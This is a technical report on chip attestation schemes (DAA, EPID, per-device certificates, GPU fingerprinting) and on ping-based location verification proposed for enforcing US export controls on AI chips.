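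The later version relies on a pairing, a function *e* that combines elements of two groups so that *e*(*p*ᵃ, *q*ᵇ) = *e*(*p*, *q*)ᵃᵇ. A pairing can confirm that hidden exponents have the right relation to each other. The chip gets its key as follows:

1. The issuer chooses a secret γ and publishes *w* = *g*₂ᵞ, along with the public values *g*₁, *g*₂, *h*₁ and *h*₂.
2. The chip chooses its secret *f* and a random *u*. It sends *C* = *h*₁ᶠ · *h*₂ᵘ and proves that it knows both numbers.
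3. The issuer chooses random numbers *x* and *v* and computes *A* = (*g*₁ · *C* · *h*₂ᵛ)^(1/(*x* + γ)). It sends *A*, *x* and *v* to the chip.
4. The chip sets *y* = *u* + *v* and confirms that *e*(*A*, *w* · *g*₂ˣ) = *e*(*g*₁ · *h*₁ᶠ · *h*₂ʸ, *g*₂).

Computing *A* requires γ, so only the issuer can create a credential. To sign, the chip multiplies *A* by a random factor so that it looks different in each signature. It also picks a random base *B*, publishes *K* = *B*ᶠ and proves that it holds a credential on the same *f*. This version omits DAA's named-base option, but Brickell and Li note that it would be easy to restore.

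Jeudy and Sanders (2025) report that EPID, which Intel's SGX processors used for attestation, is in billions of chips and is an international standard.

### Revoking a chip with a leaked key

If someone publishes a stolen key, verifiers can add its *f* to a list. For each new signature, they raise the base to each *f* on the list and check whether any result matches the pseudonym. In the toy example, suppose 7 is on the list and a signature arrives with base 4 and pseudonym 8. The verifier computes 4⁷, gets 8 and rejects the signature. A signature with the same base and pseudonym 12 passes.

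This takes the verifier one exponentiation (raising a number to a power) per entry and adds no work for the chip. If the whole private key is public, no authority has to vouch for the list, because anyone can confirm that the credential is genuine.

The check also works on old signatures, so once a chip's key *f* is extracted and made public, anyone with past logs can pick out everything that chip signed. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for revoked devices, but it seems harsh if the owner is the victim of a theft.

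The issuer can instead change the group's public key from time to time and renew the credentials of unrevoked chips only. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) describes this alternative. Verifiers no longer need the revocation list, but each chip depends on the issuer for its next credential. If the manufacturer is the issuer, it can retire a chip by declining to renew its credential, even though it can't tell which signatures the chip made.

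### Revoking a chip by its past signatures

A careful thief can use a stolen EPID key without publishing it. Brickell and Li give the example of a server that sends film-decryption keys to genuine devices. A thief uses a stolen EPID key to get a decryption key, then hides the decryption key in copying software. Investigators who take the software apart can find the decryption key and trace it to the EPID signature used to get it, but they still don't have *f*.

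Under DAA with random bases, a server that receives a bad signature can do nothing about the chip that made it. With a named base, the server can block the chip's pseudonym, but it can't warn other verifiers because the chip has a different pseudonym with each of them. EPID lets the revocation manager, who may also be the issuer, put the base and pseudonym from the bad signature on a list. Every chip that signs afterwards has to prove that it did not produce any signature on the list.

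Suppose the list contains base 3 and pseudonym 2, and the honest chip with *f* = 5 wants to sign. It could show that 3⁵ gives 13, not 2, but then every verifier with the list would see 13 and could recognise the chip. In the 2007 version, the chip hides the comparison behind a random number, say 2:

- It raises the listed base to that power: 3² = 9.
- It raises the listed pseudonym to the same power: 2² = 4.
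- It raises the first result to the power *f*: 9⁵ leaves a remainder of 8.

Since 8 differs from 4, this chip didn't make the listed signature. For the chip with *f* = 7, the last step gives 9⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers match, so the proof fails. The honest chip picks a new random number each time, so it never shows the same values twice. It also has to prove that it did the arithmetic correctly.

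The chip needs a separate comparison for each entry on the list, because a proof that it didn't make one signature doesn't cover the others, so the extra work grows in proportion to the list's length. In the elliptic-curve version, signing takes 4 exponentiations with an empty list and 3 more for each entry. With 1,000 entries the chip needs 3,004, about 750 times as many as with an empty list. The verifier needs 2 more for each entry. Proving all the comparisons together reduces the extra work per entry to 2 exponentiations for the chip and 1 for the verifier, but the total still grows with the list.

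The signatures also get longer. With the number sizes that Brickell and Li recommended in 2007, each entry adds 638 bytes, so 1,000 entries would add 638 kilobytes to a signature of 2.8 kilobytes. This overhead applies to every honest chip each time it signs.

Brickell and Li accepted that proofs would grow with each revocation because they expected revocation to be rare. They thought a chip's owner would have to attack it physically to extract a well-protected key, and that few would do so. The cheap attacks on Intel processors make that expectation less safe. Jeudy and Sanders have proposed a version with more efficient revocation that should also resist quantum computers. Earlier quantum-resistant designs had the same problem of growing proofs.

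The 2007 version also had a third method, which let the issuer revoke a particular chip it had sold by using the pseudonym recorded when the chip joined. The issuer could do this without knowing *f* or being able to recognise the chip's earlier signatures. A manufacturer may therefore still be able to make a chosen chip fail attestation, even when attestation is anonymous. The later paper omits this method and argues that a stolen or resold device needs no revocation because it is still genuine.

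### Who can uncover a signer

In DAA and EPID, nobody can identify a signer, not even the issuer, whereas in a group signature with opening, the group manager can identify any signer. The issuer knows which chips joined, but it never learns *f* and has no master secret for opening signatures.

Brickell and Li considered adding an opening operation, which would have made revocation simpler and more efficient. They rejected it because the manager could then trace any device at any time without the user's knowledge. In EPID, a user can check whether a chip is on the revocation lists it receives. If it isn't, the user knows that nobody is tracing it.

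A revocation manager could still misuse the lists to learn which GPU made a certain honest signature. It could list that signature and then ask every GPU in the group to attest, and the one that failed would be the signer. This would be slow and would need the cooperation of all the owners, and the signing GPU's owner would find out. It is a much weaker power than opening.

A dishonest issuer could more easily identify signers by making the groups small. If it secretly gave the hospital's server a group public key that no other chip used, a signature that verified under that key would identify the server. Catarineu and colleagues suggest that users regularly fetch the public key anonymously, so that the issuer can't tell whom it is answering, and check for differences. *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Leung, Chen and Mitchell, 2007) discusses a related problem,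 discovered by Rudolph, in which the issuer hides identifying information in certificates and colludes with verifiers.

Someone with access to the chip may also be able to test it against old signatures. If the hospital used a named base, an investigator could have the chip sign under the same basename and compare the pseudonyms. Random bases should prevent this, but the TPM 2.0 interface had a flaw, which Camenisch and colleagues say Acar and colleagues pointed out. It let the host computer choose a number and learn that number raised to the power *f*. Whoever later took over the computer could do this with the base from an old signature and check whether the chip had made that signature. The flaw also reduced the protection of *f* from 128 bits to about 85 on a typical 256-bit curve. Camenisch and colleagues proposed changes to the interface, and the Trusted Computing Group had adopted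 some of them by the time their paper appeared.

The chip or its host can also reveal the chip's identity. A tampered chip could hide its identity in a number that is supposed to be random, and the host can attach an identifying label to each message. In the hospital's case, the host belongs to the cloud company, which already knows which GPU it has rented out. Anonymous attestation can keep that information from the hospital and the manufacturer only if the cloud company doesn't pass it on.

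### Shared keys and short-lived certificates

*A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes the TPM's anonymous schemes as complex and hard to deploy in large networks. Simpler methods use ordinary signatures but hide the chip's identity less thoroughly.

A manufacturer can give the same key to a whole batch of chips. The FIDO Alliance (2015), an industry group for login without passwords, describes an option in which devices of the same model typically share an attestation key. The verifier then learns only the model from the key. If a batch has 100,000 chips, any of them could have made a given signature, and even the manufacturer can't tell from the signature which one did.

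But one stolen key compromises the whole batch. If the manufacturer revokes it, 100,000 chips fail attestation at once. Akama and colleagues call it impossible to revoke a key that many login devices share. Smaller batches limit the damage but weaken anonymity in the same proportion. Suppose each chip has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance each year of having its key extracted. A batch of 100,000 then has a 63% chance of having its key stolen within the year. A batch of 1,000 has a 1% chance, but each chip is hidden among only 1,000.

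One key per cloud provider, as with AMD's VLEK, involves the same trade-off and also reveals the provider.

Another option is for a trusted issuer, essentially a Privacy CA, to give the chip short-lived certificates. The chip identifies itself to the issuer, gets a certificate that lasts perhaps a day, and uses it with relying parties. The hospital can link sessions that use the same certificate but not sessions that use different ones. The issuer can retire a chip by refusing its next request, so verifiers don't need a long revocation list. With one-day certificates, a stolen key would work for at most a day after the issuer stopped renewing its certificate.

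Apple runs a service of this kind for logging in to websites. According to the Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support*, documentation for an open-source login system, Apple's authority creates a new certificate for each login credential. It receives the credential's public key and a hash of some login data, and it stores neither. Websites don't learn which device is logging in. But users have to trust Apple to discard the data, because the authority sees the same public key that the website later receives.

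Automata Network's *WebAuthn Attestation Types*, a guide to such login methods, says that even someone with the authority's logs can't connect a certificate to a device. This is true only if the logs don't record which device received which certificate, or if the authority can't recognise the certificates it issues. Blind signatures, which let an authority sign a key it can't see, make the latter possible. The authority would then know, for example, that a chip had collected ten certificates, but not where it had used them.

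### What the issuer, verifier and regulator learn

In the table, the regulator is an authority that can make both the issuer and the verifier hand over their records. The entries assume that firmware versions, network addresses and other details don't identify the chip, and that nobody has extracted its key or tampered with it.

| Method | Issuer learns | Verifier learns | Regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
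| Per-device certificate | Which key belongs to which chip | Which certified key signed, every time | Which chip made each recorded signature |
| Privacy CA | Which chip received each certificate | That the chip is genuine, with no link between certificates | Which chip signed, if the authority kept records |
| Group signature with opening | Who joined, and who signed any signature it opens | That one of *N* chips signed | Which chip signed, if the manager opens the signature |
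| DAA or EPID with random bases | Which chips joined | That one of *N* chips signed | Which chips joined, but not which one signed |
| DAA with one basename per verifier | Which chips joined | When the same chip returns, under a pseudonym | The pseudonym's history with that verifier, but not which chip it belongs to |
| One key per batch | Which chips are in the batch | Which batch the chip is from | Which batch the chip is from |
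| One key per provider | Which provider has the key, and perhaps which chips | Which provider owns the chip | The provider, and perhaps a list of its chips |
| Short-lived certificate, ordinary issue | Which chip received each certificate | Which sessions used the same certificate | Which chip signed, if the issuer kept records |
| Short-lived certificate, blind issue | Which chips collected certificates, and how many | Which sessions used the same certificate | Which chips collected certificates, but not which one signed |

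## Why did data-centre chips return to per-device certificates?

Intel moved away from anonymous attestation mainly because data centres wanted to check processors themselves instead of calling an Intel service. Anonymous signatures could have met most of the needs that Intel cited. The stronger arguments for per-device certificates are that they make a stolen key easier to deal with, and that quantum-resistant replacements for ordinary signatures are much further along than replacements for anonymous signatures. Only Intel had to switch, because AMD and NVIDIA built their data-centre attestation on per-device certificates.

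### Intel's first attestation service

Intel created a free attestation service for SGX because it had seen how few services let people use TPMs for general-purpose attestation. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) explains that the company chose EPID to protect users' privacy. SGX first appeared in processors for personal computers, where a permanent identifier could have let every company that checked a laptop recognise its owner.

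A platform had to join a group before it could attest. According to Chen and colleagues' paper on OPERA, the platform sent Intel its permanent identifier, the PPID, and its firmware version. Intel then grouped it with all other platforms that had the same processor type and firmware version. Each group contained millions of machines. Intel knew which platforms had joined, but a later signature showed only the group. In a group of two million, an observer would still need about 21 bits of information to identify the platform.

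A company that wanted to check evidence had to register with Intel and choose between "linkable" and "unlinkable" signatures. According to Intel's specification for the service, the service's response to a linkable signature included a pseudonym that let the company recognise a returning platform. The choice covered all of the company's checks, and the service rejected evidence signed the other way.

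Intel also controlled revocation. It kept separate lists of leaked private keys, revoked groups and signatures from suspect platforms. Grouping platforms by firmware version also let Intel report that a group was out of date after a security flaw came to light, without knowing which machine had produced the evidence.

### Intel's reasons for the change

In December 2018, Intel reported that large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to run their own attestation. It had just released DCAP, the set of tools that lets them do so with ordinary certificates. Intel's *Orientation Guide*, published in 2019, lists four problems that third-party attestation would address:

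- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where machines can't reach internet services.
- Some are reluctant to let a third party make decisions about trust for them.
- Distributed applications, such as peer-to-peer networks, benefit from not having a single point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with the privacy EPID provides.

Only the conflict with privacy is a reason to identify the chip, and Intel says little about it. On a more recent page about attestation, Intel describes the need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted", but doesn't say who forbids anonymity. One plausible case is a company that wants to admit only its own machines to its network.

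Anonymous signatures allow offline checking, in-house decisions and distributed verification. Customers had to go through Intel only because Intel's software encrypted the evidence. Intel could have removed that encryption and published the groups' keys and revocation lists, and OPERA later showed that customers could verify EPID signatures themselves. Ordinary certificates were probably easier for data centres to adopt because standard software already handles them, but Intel doesn't list this reason.

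The change also let the platform's owner decide which enclaves could run and which could read the PPID, through a new feature called Flexible Launch Control. Intel had previously made those decisions, partly to prevent abuse where privacy mattered. Giving the owner control makes sense in a data centre, where the owner already knows which machine is which, but it does not hide the machine's identity from the owner's customers.

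Chen and colleagues saw a dilemma in the new design. Users who can obtain the platform certificates can check the evidence themselves, but they also learn which platform they are using. If only the cloud company has the certificates, users have to trust its verifier, and a dishonest company could run a program on a machine with no SGX protection and report that the program had passed verification. Intel's certificates are now available to whoever checks the evidence, so the hospital can verify a rented server without trusting the cloud company, but it can also recognise that server the next time.

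Most data centres soon lost the option of anonymous attestation because their hardware didn't support it. According to Intel's support pages, Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 processors, which are for small servers, support both methods, but the larger third-generation Xeon Scalable processors don't support EPID, the anonymous one.

Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025. In its notice, Intel said that many of the products using the service were past the end of their servicing life and that more recent ones supported only ordinary certificates. These reasons explain the timing of the closure but not the original decision to move away from EPID, because Intel itself had left EPID out of the newer products.

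In the notice, Intel directed customers to DCAP or to Trust Authority, its newer online service. In 2018 Intel had said it did not intend to build a service on DCAP "at this time". Customers who moved to Trust Authority gave up the anonymity of the old service and still depend on Intel for every check.

### Stolen keys

Stolen keys are a better reason to identify each chip individually than the ones Intel gives. Rezabek and colleagues report that researchers have extracted attestation keys from real processors.

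Suppose a thief uses one stolen key to imitate 1,000 servers. Unlinkable EPID signatures would not reveal that they came from the same key, so the fake servers would look like separate honest machines. If the key has a per-device certificate, all 1,000 servers present the same one, and a hospital checking them can see that supposedly different machines share an identity. Intel can then revoke that certificate without affecting any other platform.

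Revocation is also harder under an anonymous scheme. If investigators find neither the stolen EPID key nor a signature made with it, Intel can only revoke the entire group. Millions of genuine machines would then fail attestation until they joined a new group.

After a theft, the hospital would also want to know whether it had ever sent the thief a decryption key. With named certificates, it can search its logs for the revoked certificate. If the chip used unlinkable EPID signatures instead, the hospital can search old logs only if someone recovers the chip's secret number *f*. Using a forged signature to block the stolen signing key stops future forgeries but doesn't reveal earlier ones.

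Named certificates alone don't reveal that a key has been stolen. A thief who imitates just one server, and attests no more often than a real one would, may go unnoticed for a long time. Intel had help when it revoked a stolen key in November 2025, because researchers had made public the bot that was using the key.

EPID's linkable signatures would have reduced the difference, because the hospital could have blocked the thief's pseudonym. Every other verifier would still have had to discover the fraud separately. Brickell and Li note that privacy advocates disliked the linkable option in DAA because it let a verifier link a user's transactions.

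Security therefore requires that someone can revoke a single chip, but not that every customer can identify it. Short-lived certificates would meet that requirement, but each chip would need to contact the issuer regularly, which would be inconvenient in data centres without internet access.

### Proof of Cloud

Knowing which machine produced the evidence can also help a customer avoid physical attacks. Intel and AMD design their confidential computing to withstand a malicious hypervisor but not active tampering with the hardware, so a customer may want to know that the server is in a building where strangers can't tamper with it. Proof of Cloud, the 2025 design by Rezabek and colleagues, combines the processor's evidence with evidence from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Recognising the TPM shows that the server belongs to a known data centre.

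The check has to rule out a trick in which a dishonest operator runs the protected virtual machine on a server in its own basement but forwards all questions for the TPM to an honest server in the cloud. Each piece of evidence would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. In the version for customers who rent a whole physical server, the design prevents this as follows:

1. The cloud company issues a certificate for the permanent key of the server's TPM.
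2. When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the hypervisor and of a virtual TPM, a program that provides TPM functions to virtual machines.
3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the server is in the recorded state. The physical TPM signs a statement that covers this key.
4. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into the evidence that the processor signs.
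5. The verifier checks both pieces of evidence, confirms that they contain its nonce and that their measurements agree, and follows the TPM's certificate up to the cloud company.

The TPM's certificate identifies the server, and the other checks show that the virtual machine is running on that server. The measurements can't identify the server because two machines with the same software produce the same values.

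Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype of the design on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and found that it added little delay. They also give a formal proof that the design resists attackers who control all the host's software. It does not yet work on AMD's processors, which lack the registers needed to record software that loads after a virtual machine starts.

The guarantee depends on the cloud company issuing TPM certificates only for machines in its data centres, and on its staff not attacking the hardware. The researchers argue that the company would lose more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. They also assume that the company erases sensitive keys from any server that leaves the building. If it forgot, a server sold second-hand might still appear to be in the data centre.

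A TPM's certificates often reveal the cloud region and zone, which a customer might want to keep private. One solution is to run the comparison inside the protected virtual machine and release only a yes or no. The researchers also propose a zero-knowledge proof that the two pieces of evidence match and that the TPM's certificate leads to one of a list of approved cloud companies. The verifier would learn that the server was in an approved company's data centre, but not which company or which server.

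The same method could work with a list of a company's PPIDs. The company would arrange the list as a Merkle tree, in which hashes are paired and hashed again until only one is left. With 50,000 PPIDs on the list, a server needs a chain of 16 hashes to show that its own is included, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. The zero-knowledge proof would show that the server has a valid chain without revealing the chain or the PPID.

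Rezabek and colleagues have not built this part, and they expect the main difficulty to be persuading cloud companies to publish the necessary lists. A full list of PPIDs would, for example, reveal the size of a company's fleet. Still, the proposal shows that a customer could confirm that a server is in a guarded building without learning which server it is.

### Identifying GPUs by their physical behaviour

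An anonymous signature hides a chip's identity only if nothing else about the chip reveals it. No two GPUs are physically identical, and a program running on one can measure the differences. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses these differences to recognise individual NVIDIA H200s without a cryptographic key. The aim is to check where a GPU is even when its owner may have extracted its attestation key.

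Their program makes the GPU's many small processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it gets, which shows its place in the order. Small manufacturing differences affect which units are first, so the order varies from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets how long each unit waits before joining the race, so a GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed, and its owner can't simply replay an old one.

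The researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. They kept eight of each set of ten runs as a reference and used the other two as tests. The distance between two fingerprints *a* and *b* was the sum of the differences between their entries,

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

and they matched each test run to the closest reference. This identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran two tests and used the better match, they got every GPU right, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

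Identifying one GPU among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits of information, compared with 4.6 bits for one among 24. As a rough guide, suppose each of the 23 wrong GPUs in the single-run test independently had about a 0.05% chance of matching better than the right one. At that rate, around 50 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 would match better than the right one. The errors may instead come from a few unusually noisy runs, in which case fleet size would matter less. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per GPU at a larger scale, and they have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes.

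Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, instead measured how long each processing unit takes to read from various parts of memory. Their program needs no special permissions. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average reading time, so the pattern is very stable, at least over a few hours. Their method also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but these were different models with different numbers of processing units. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel's experiment is better evidence that GPUs of the same model can be told apart.

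The hospital could use such a program to find out whether it had rented the same GPU twice, even if the GPU signed its evidence anonymously. NVIDIA couldn't do this from its attestation records, because the fingerprint appears only when someone runs the program. So anonymous signatures would still limit what NVIDIA learned, unless attestation itself included a fingerprint.

### Quantum computers

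A large enough quantum computer would break every anonymous scheme in use. Shor's algorithm, which runs on such computers, can factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, so it could recover a chip's secret *f* from the base and pseudonym in its signature. The original DAA and the 2007 version of EPID rely on both problems being hard, and the later version of EPID relies on the discrete logarithm problem. *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (2025) notes that group signatures built on the same kinds of mathematics are vulnerable too.

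An attacker could work out the issuer's secret from its public key and create credentials for chips that don't exist. The attacker could also compute *f* from one EPID signature and use it to identify all the others that the chip had made. Anyone could save anonymous signatures today and link them this way years later.

Quantum computers would also break the elliptic-curve signatures on Intel's current platform certificates, but replacements for ordinary signatures are ready. The US standards agency NIST finalised one quantum-resistant standard, ML-DSA, in 2024. D'Onghia and Lioy report that its signatures are 2,420 to 4,627 bytes long. For attestation they favour FN-DSA, whose signatures are 666 to 1,280 bytes, though NIST had not yet published that standard when they wrote.

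Anonymous quantum-resistant replacements have larger signatures and are less mature. Most use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Certain problems on these grids seem hard even for quantum computers. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice-Based DAA* (Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme with signatures of about 2 megabytes, at least a hundred times smaller than earlier quantum-resistant DAA signatures. A signature in the later version of EPID takes only 257 bytes.

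Comparing an anonymous signature with a whole certificate chain is fairer, because named evidence needs several signatures. If NVIDIA used ML-DSA for the five certificates in a GPU's chain and for the GPU's report, the five public keys and six signatures would take up 21 to 41 kilobytes. The 2019 anonymous signature is roughly 50 to 95 times as large.

Researchers have since made progress. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* describes a quantum-resistant EPID whose private keys are 1.5 times smaller than those of a comparable lattice-based DAA scheme and which signs up to 1.4 times faster. Its signature sizes compare well for small and medium-sized groups, which suggests that they would compare less well for groups of millions like Intel's. Cryptographers have also built related anonymous credentials under 80 kilobytes, only two to four times the size of the named chain.

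In *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Chen, Hough and El Kassem observe that every deployed DAA scheme still rests on classical assumptions and that most proposed quantum-resistant designs are only theoretical.

### Which reasons apply to GPUs?

Data centres with GPUs also want to check their chips offline and make their own decisions. NVIDIA's named certificates don't suit this especially well, because NVIDIA's tools request the status of each certificate separately. A group signature with a downloadable revocation list would avoid those requests.

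Owner privacy matters less for a data-centre GPU than for a laptop. The GPU usually serves many customers, so it doesn't reveal one person's habits, and the cloud company already knows which GPU it is. Anonymity would mainly keep the manufacturer from tracking GPUs through its records and make it harder for customers to recognise shared machines. Both benefits are real but less pressing than those for which Intel first adopted EPID.

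The risk of stolen keys applies fully to GPUs, since the owner physically possesses them and may have a motive to forge evidence. Tee and Happel note that NVIDIA's confidential computing isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. NVIDIA therefore has a good reason to make GPUs individually revocable, but short-lived certificates would allow that without a permanent identifier in the evidence.

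The size of quantum-resistant anonymous signatures matters less in a data centre than in a small security chip. Sending 2 megabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16 milliseconds, which is trivial for a GPU that attests once at the start of a job. Producing the signature is harder, because the small protected processor that holds the GPU's keys would have to compute it. A GPU's identity key is also fused into the chip, so NVIDIA has to choose a signature method before manufacture. For a GPU being designed now, it can choose ML-DSA, which is a finished standard, whereas a quantum-resistant anonymous scheme would rely on cryptography that nobody has yet deployed.

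## Why do governments want to know which chip is where?

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get them into China. Once a chip is abroad, American officials cannot reliably find out where it is. Some lawmakers therefore want exported chips to have a built-in way to verify their location. The leading proposal would use the same kind of signature that chips produce for attestation, and it depends on each chip having its own key.

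### Evidence of smuggling

The restrictions date from 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces them. For *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted chips that had reached China. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips.

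Kondi counted only chips that the documents mention, so the real number is almost certainly much higher. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 900 times as many as in Kondi's records. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher Tavenner interviews, says that court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess what share of smuggling is undetected. The total is twice the known amount if that share is 50%, and ten times if it is 90%.

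Some of the known smuggling cases are large. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* refers to a ring with sales of $2.5 billion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still saying there was no evidence of any diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA has every reason to play the problem down, so his admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, but weak evidence of its scale.

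Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a distributor or shell company imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it.

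It can be hard to tell a smuggler from a large customer. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, and Kondi found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. In his written testimony to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added that NVIDIA was still investigating, but neither his testimony nor Kondi's finding establishes where the hardware went.

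BIS uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers to look for smuggling. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device in a crate can no longer track the servers once someone has unpacked them and thrown the crate away.

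### How a reply can limit a chip's distance

In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The message can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Suppose a buyer in Malaysia has promised to keep its GPUs there, and a trusted organisation runs a "landmark" server in Singapore. Each check works as follows:

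1. The server sends a nonce to one of the GPUs and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. It checks the signature against the certificate for that GPU.
5. It converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a distance *d* of at most

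*d* ≤ (200 × *t*) / 2 = 100*t* km

If a server in Singapore gets the GPU's answer in 10 milliseconds, the GPU is within 1,000 km of the server. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the GPU can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

The GPU is usually much closer than the limit. Suppose it is 300 km away, but the cable takes a 500 km route and the network equipment and signing add 2 milliseconds. The round trip then takes 5 + 2 = 7 milliseconds, and the server can conclude only that the GPU is within 700 km. The server could subtract the signing time only if it was certain that no smuggler could make the GPU sign faster.

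A smuggler could also try to answer faster than fibre allows by using radio. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a chip with a dedicated radio link could answer within 10 milliseconds from nearly 1,500 km away, though a link that long would be expensive. A cautious regulator could use the higher speed in the formula, and a 10-millisecond answer in Singapore would still rule out Hainan.

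A slow answer is weak evidence, because the chip may be far away or the network may just be busy. The owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive early. A smuggled chip can therefore fail the check or not respond, but it can't use a relay in Malaysia to appear close to Singapore, because the relay would have to forward the nonce to China and wait for the signature.

Several servers can narrow the area. If two servers are 1,000 km apart and a GPU responds to each in 6 milliseconds, the GPU is within 600 km of both, so it must be in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 660 km long.

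The method is least useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there could by itself rule out China only if the reply took less than 1.4 milliseconds. This limit matters because some of the shipments Kondi found went through Vietnam.

GPS is far more precise than delay-based checks, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that delay-based checks would be much harder to fake and still precise enough to enforce export controls.

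### Why the signature must come from a known chip

Without a signature, any computer in Malaysia could answer in time. A signature that only proves the answer came from a genuine GPU isn't enough either. Suppose an exporter sends 100 GPUs to Malaysia, and the buyer keeps one and ships 99 to Shenzhen. If all 100 used the same key, or anonymous signatures that nobody could link, the remaining GPU could answer every message. The server would receive 100 fast, valid answers, just as it would if the whole shipment were still in Malaysia.

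With per-device certificates, the server sends each GPU a challenge that only that GPU's key can sign. The GPU in Malaysia can respond only for itself, and the other 99 are too far away to respond in time. They can't sign their responses before they leave, because each challenge contains a new nonce.

The signature shows where the key is, which is also where the chip is unless someone has copied the key. A smuggler who extracted the keys from the 99 GPUs could load them onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia and pass every check. The cheap attacks on Intel processors make this a serious possibility, and Tee and Happel's physical fingerprints are meant to solve this problem. But the smuggler would have to attack each GPU separately, which would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

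### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways to find out where exported chips are. It considers inspections (in person, by mail and by video), inventory software, and automatic geolocation, which can use GPS, the layout of the network around the chip, or pings.

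The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

The researchers simulated how many diverted chips physical inspections and pings would each find in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. Inspectors are still necessary because a failed ping only shows that something may be wrong, and someone has to visit the site to find out whether the chip was moved, broke down or lost its connection.

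CSET describes the likely cost as feasible but not trivial. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary, gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 servers. The highest of these cost figures is only about the price of 400 advanced chips, but it leaves out inspections, staff and the cost to owners of keeping their chips reachable, which may well add up to more than the cost of the servers.

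CSET expects an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so a small router delay can spoil the result. Pings can often distinguish Malaysia from China, but they can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres.

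Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check. And a chip can't answer a ping while it is in a crate, so a smuggler may have several weeks before anyone notices that it has not come online.

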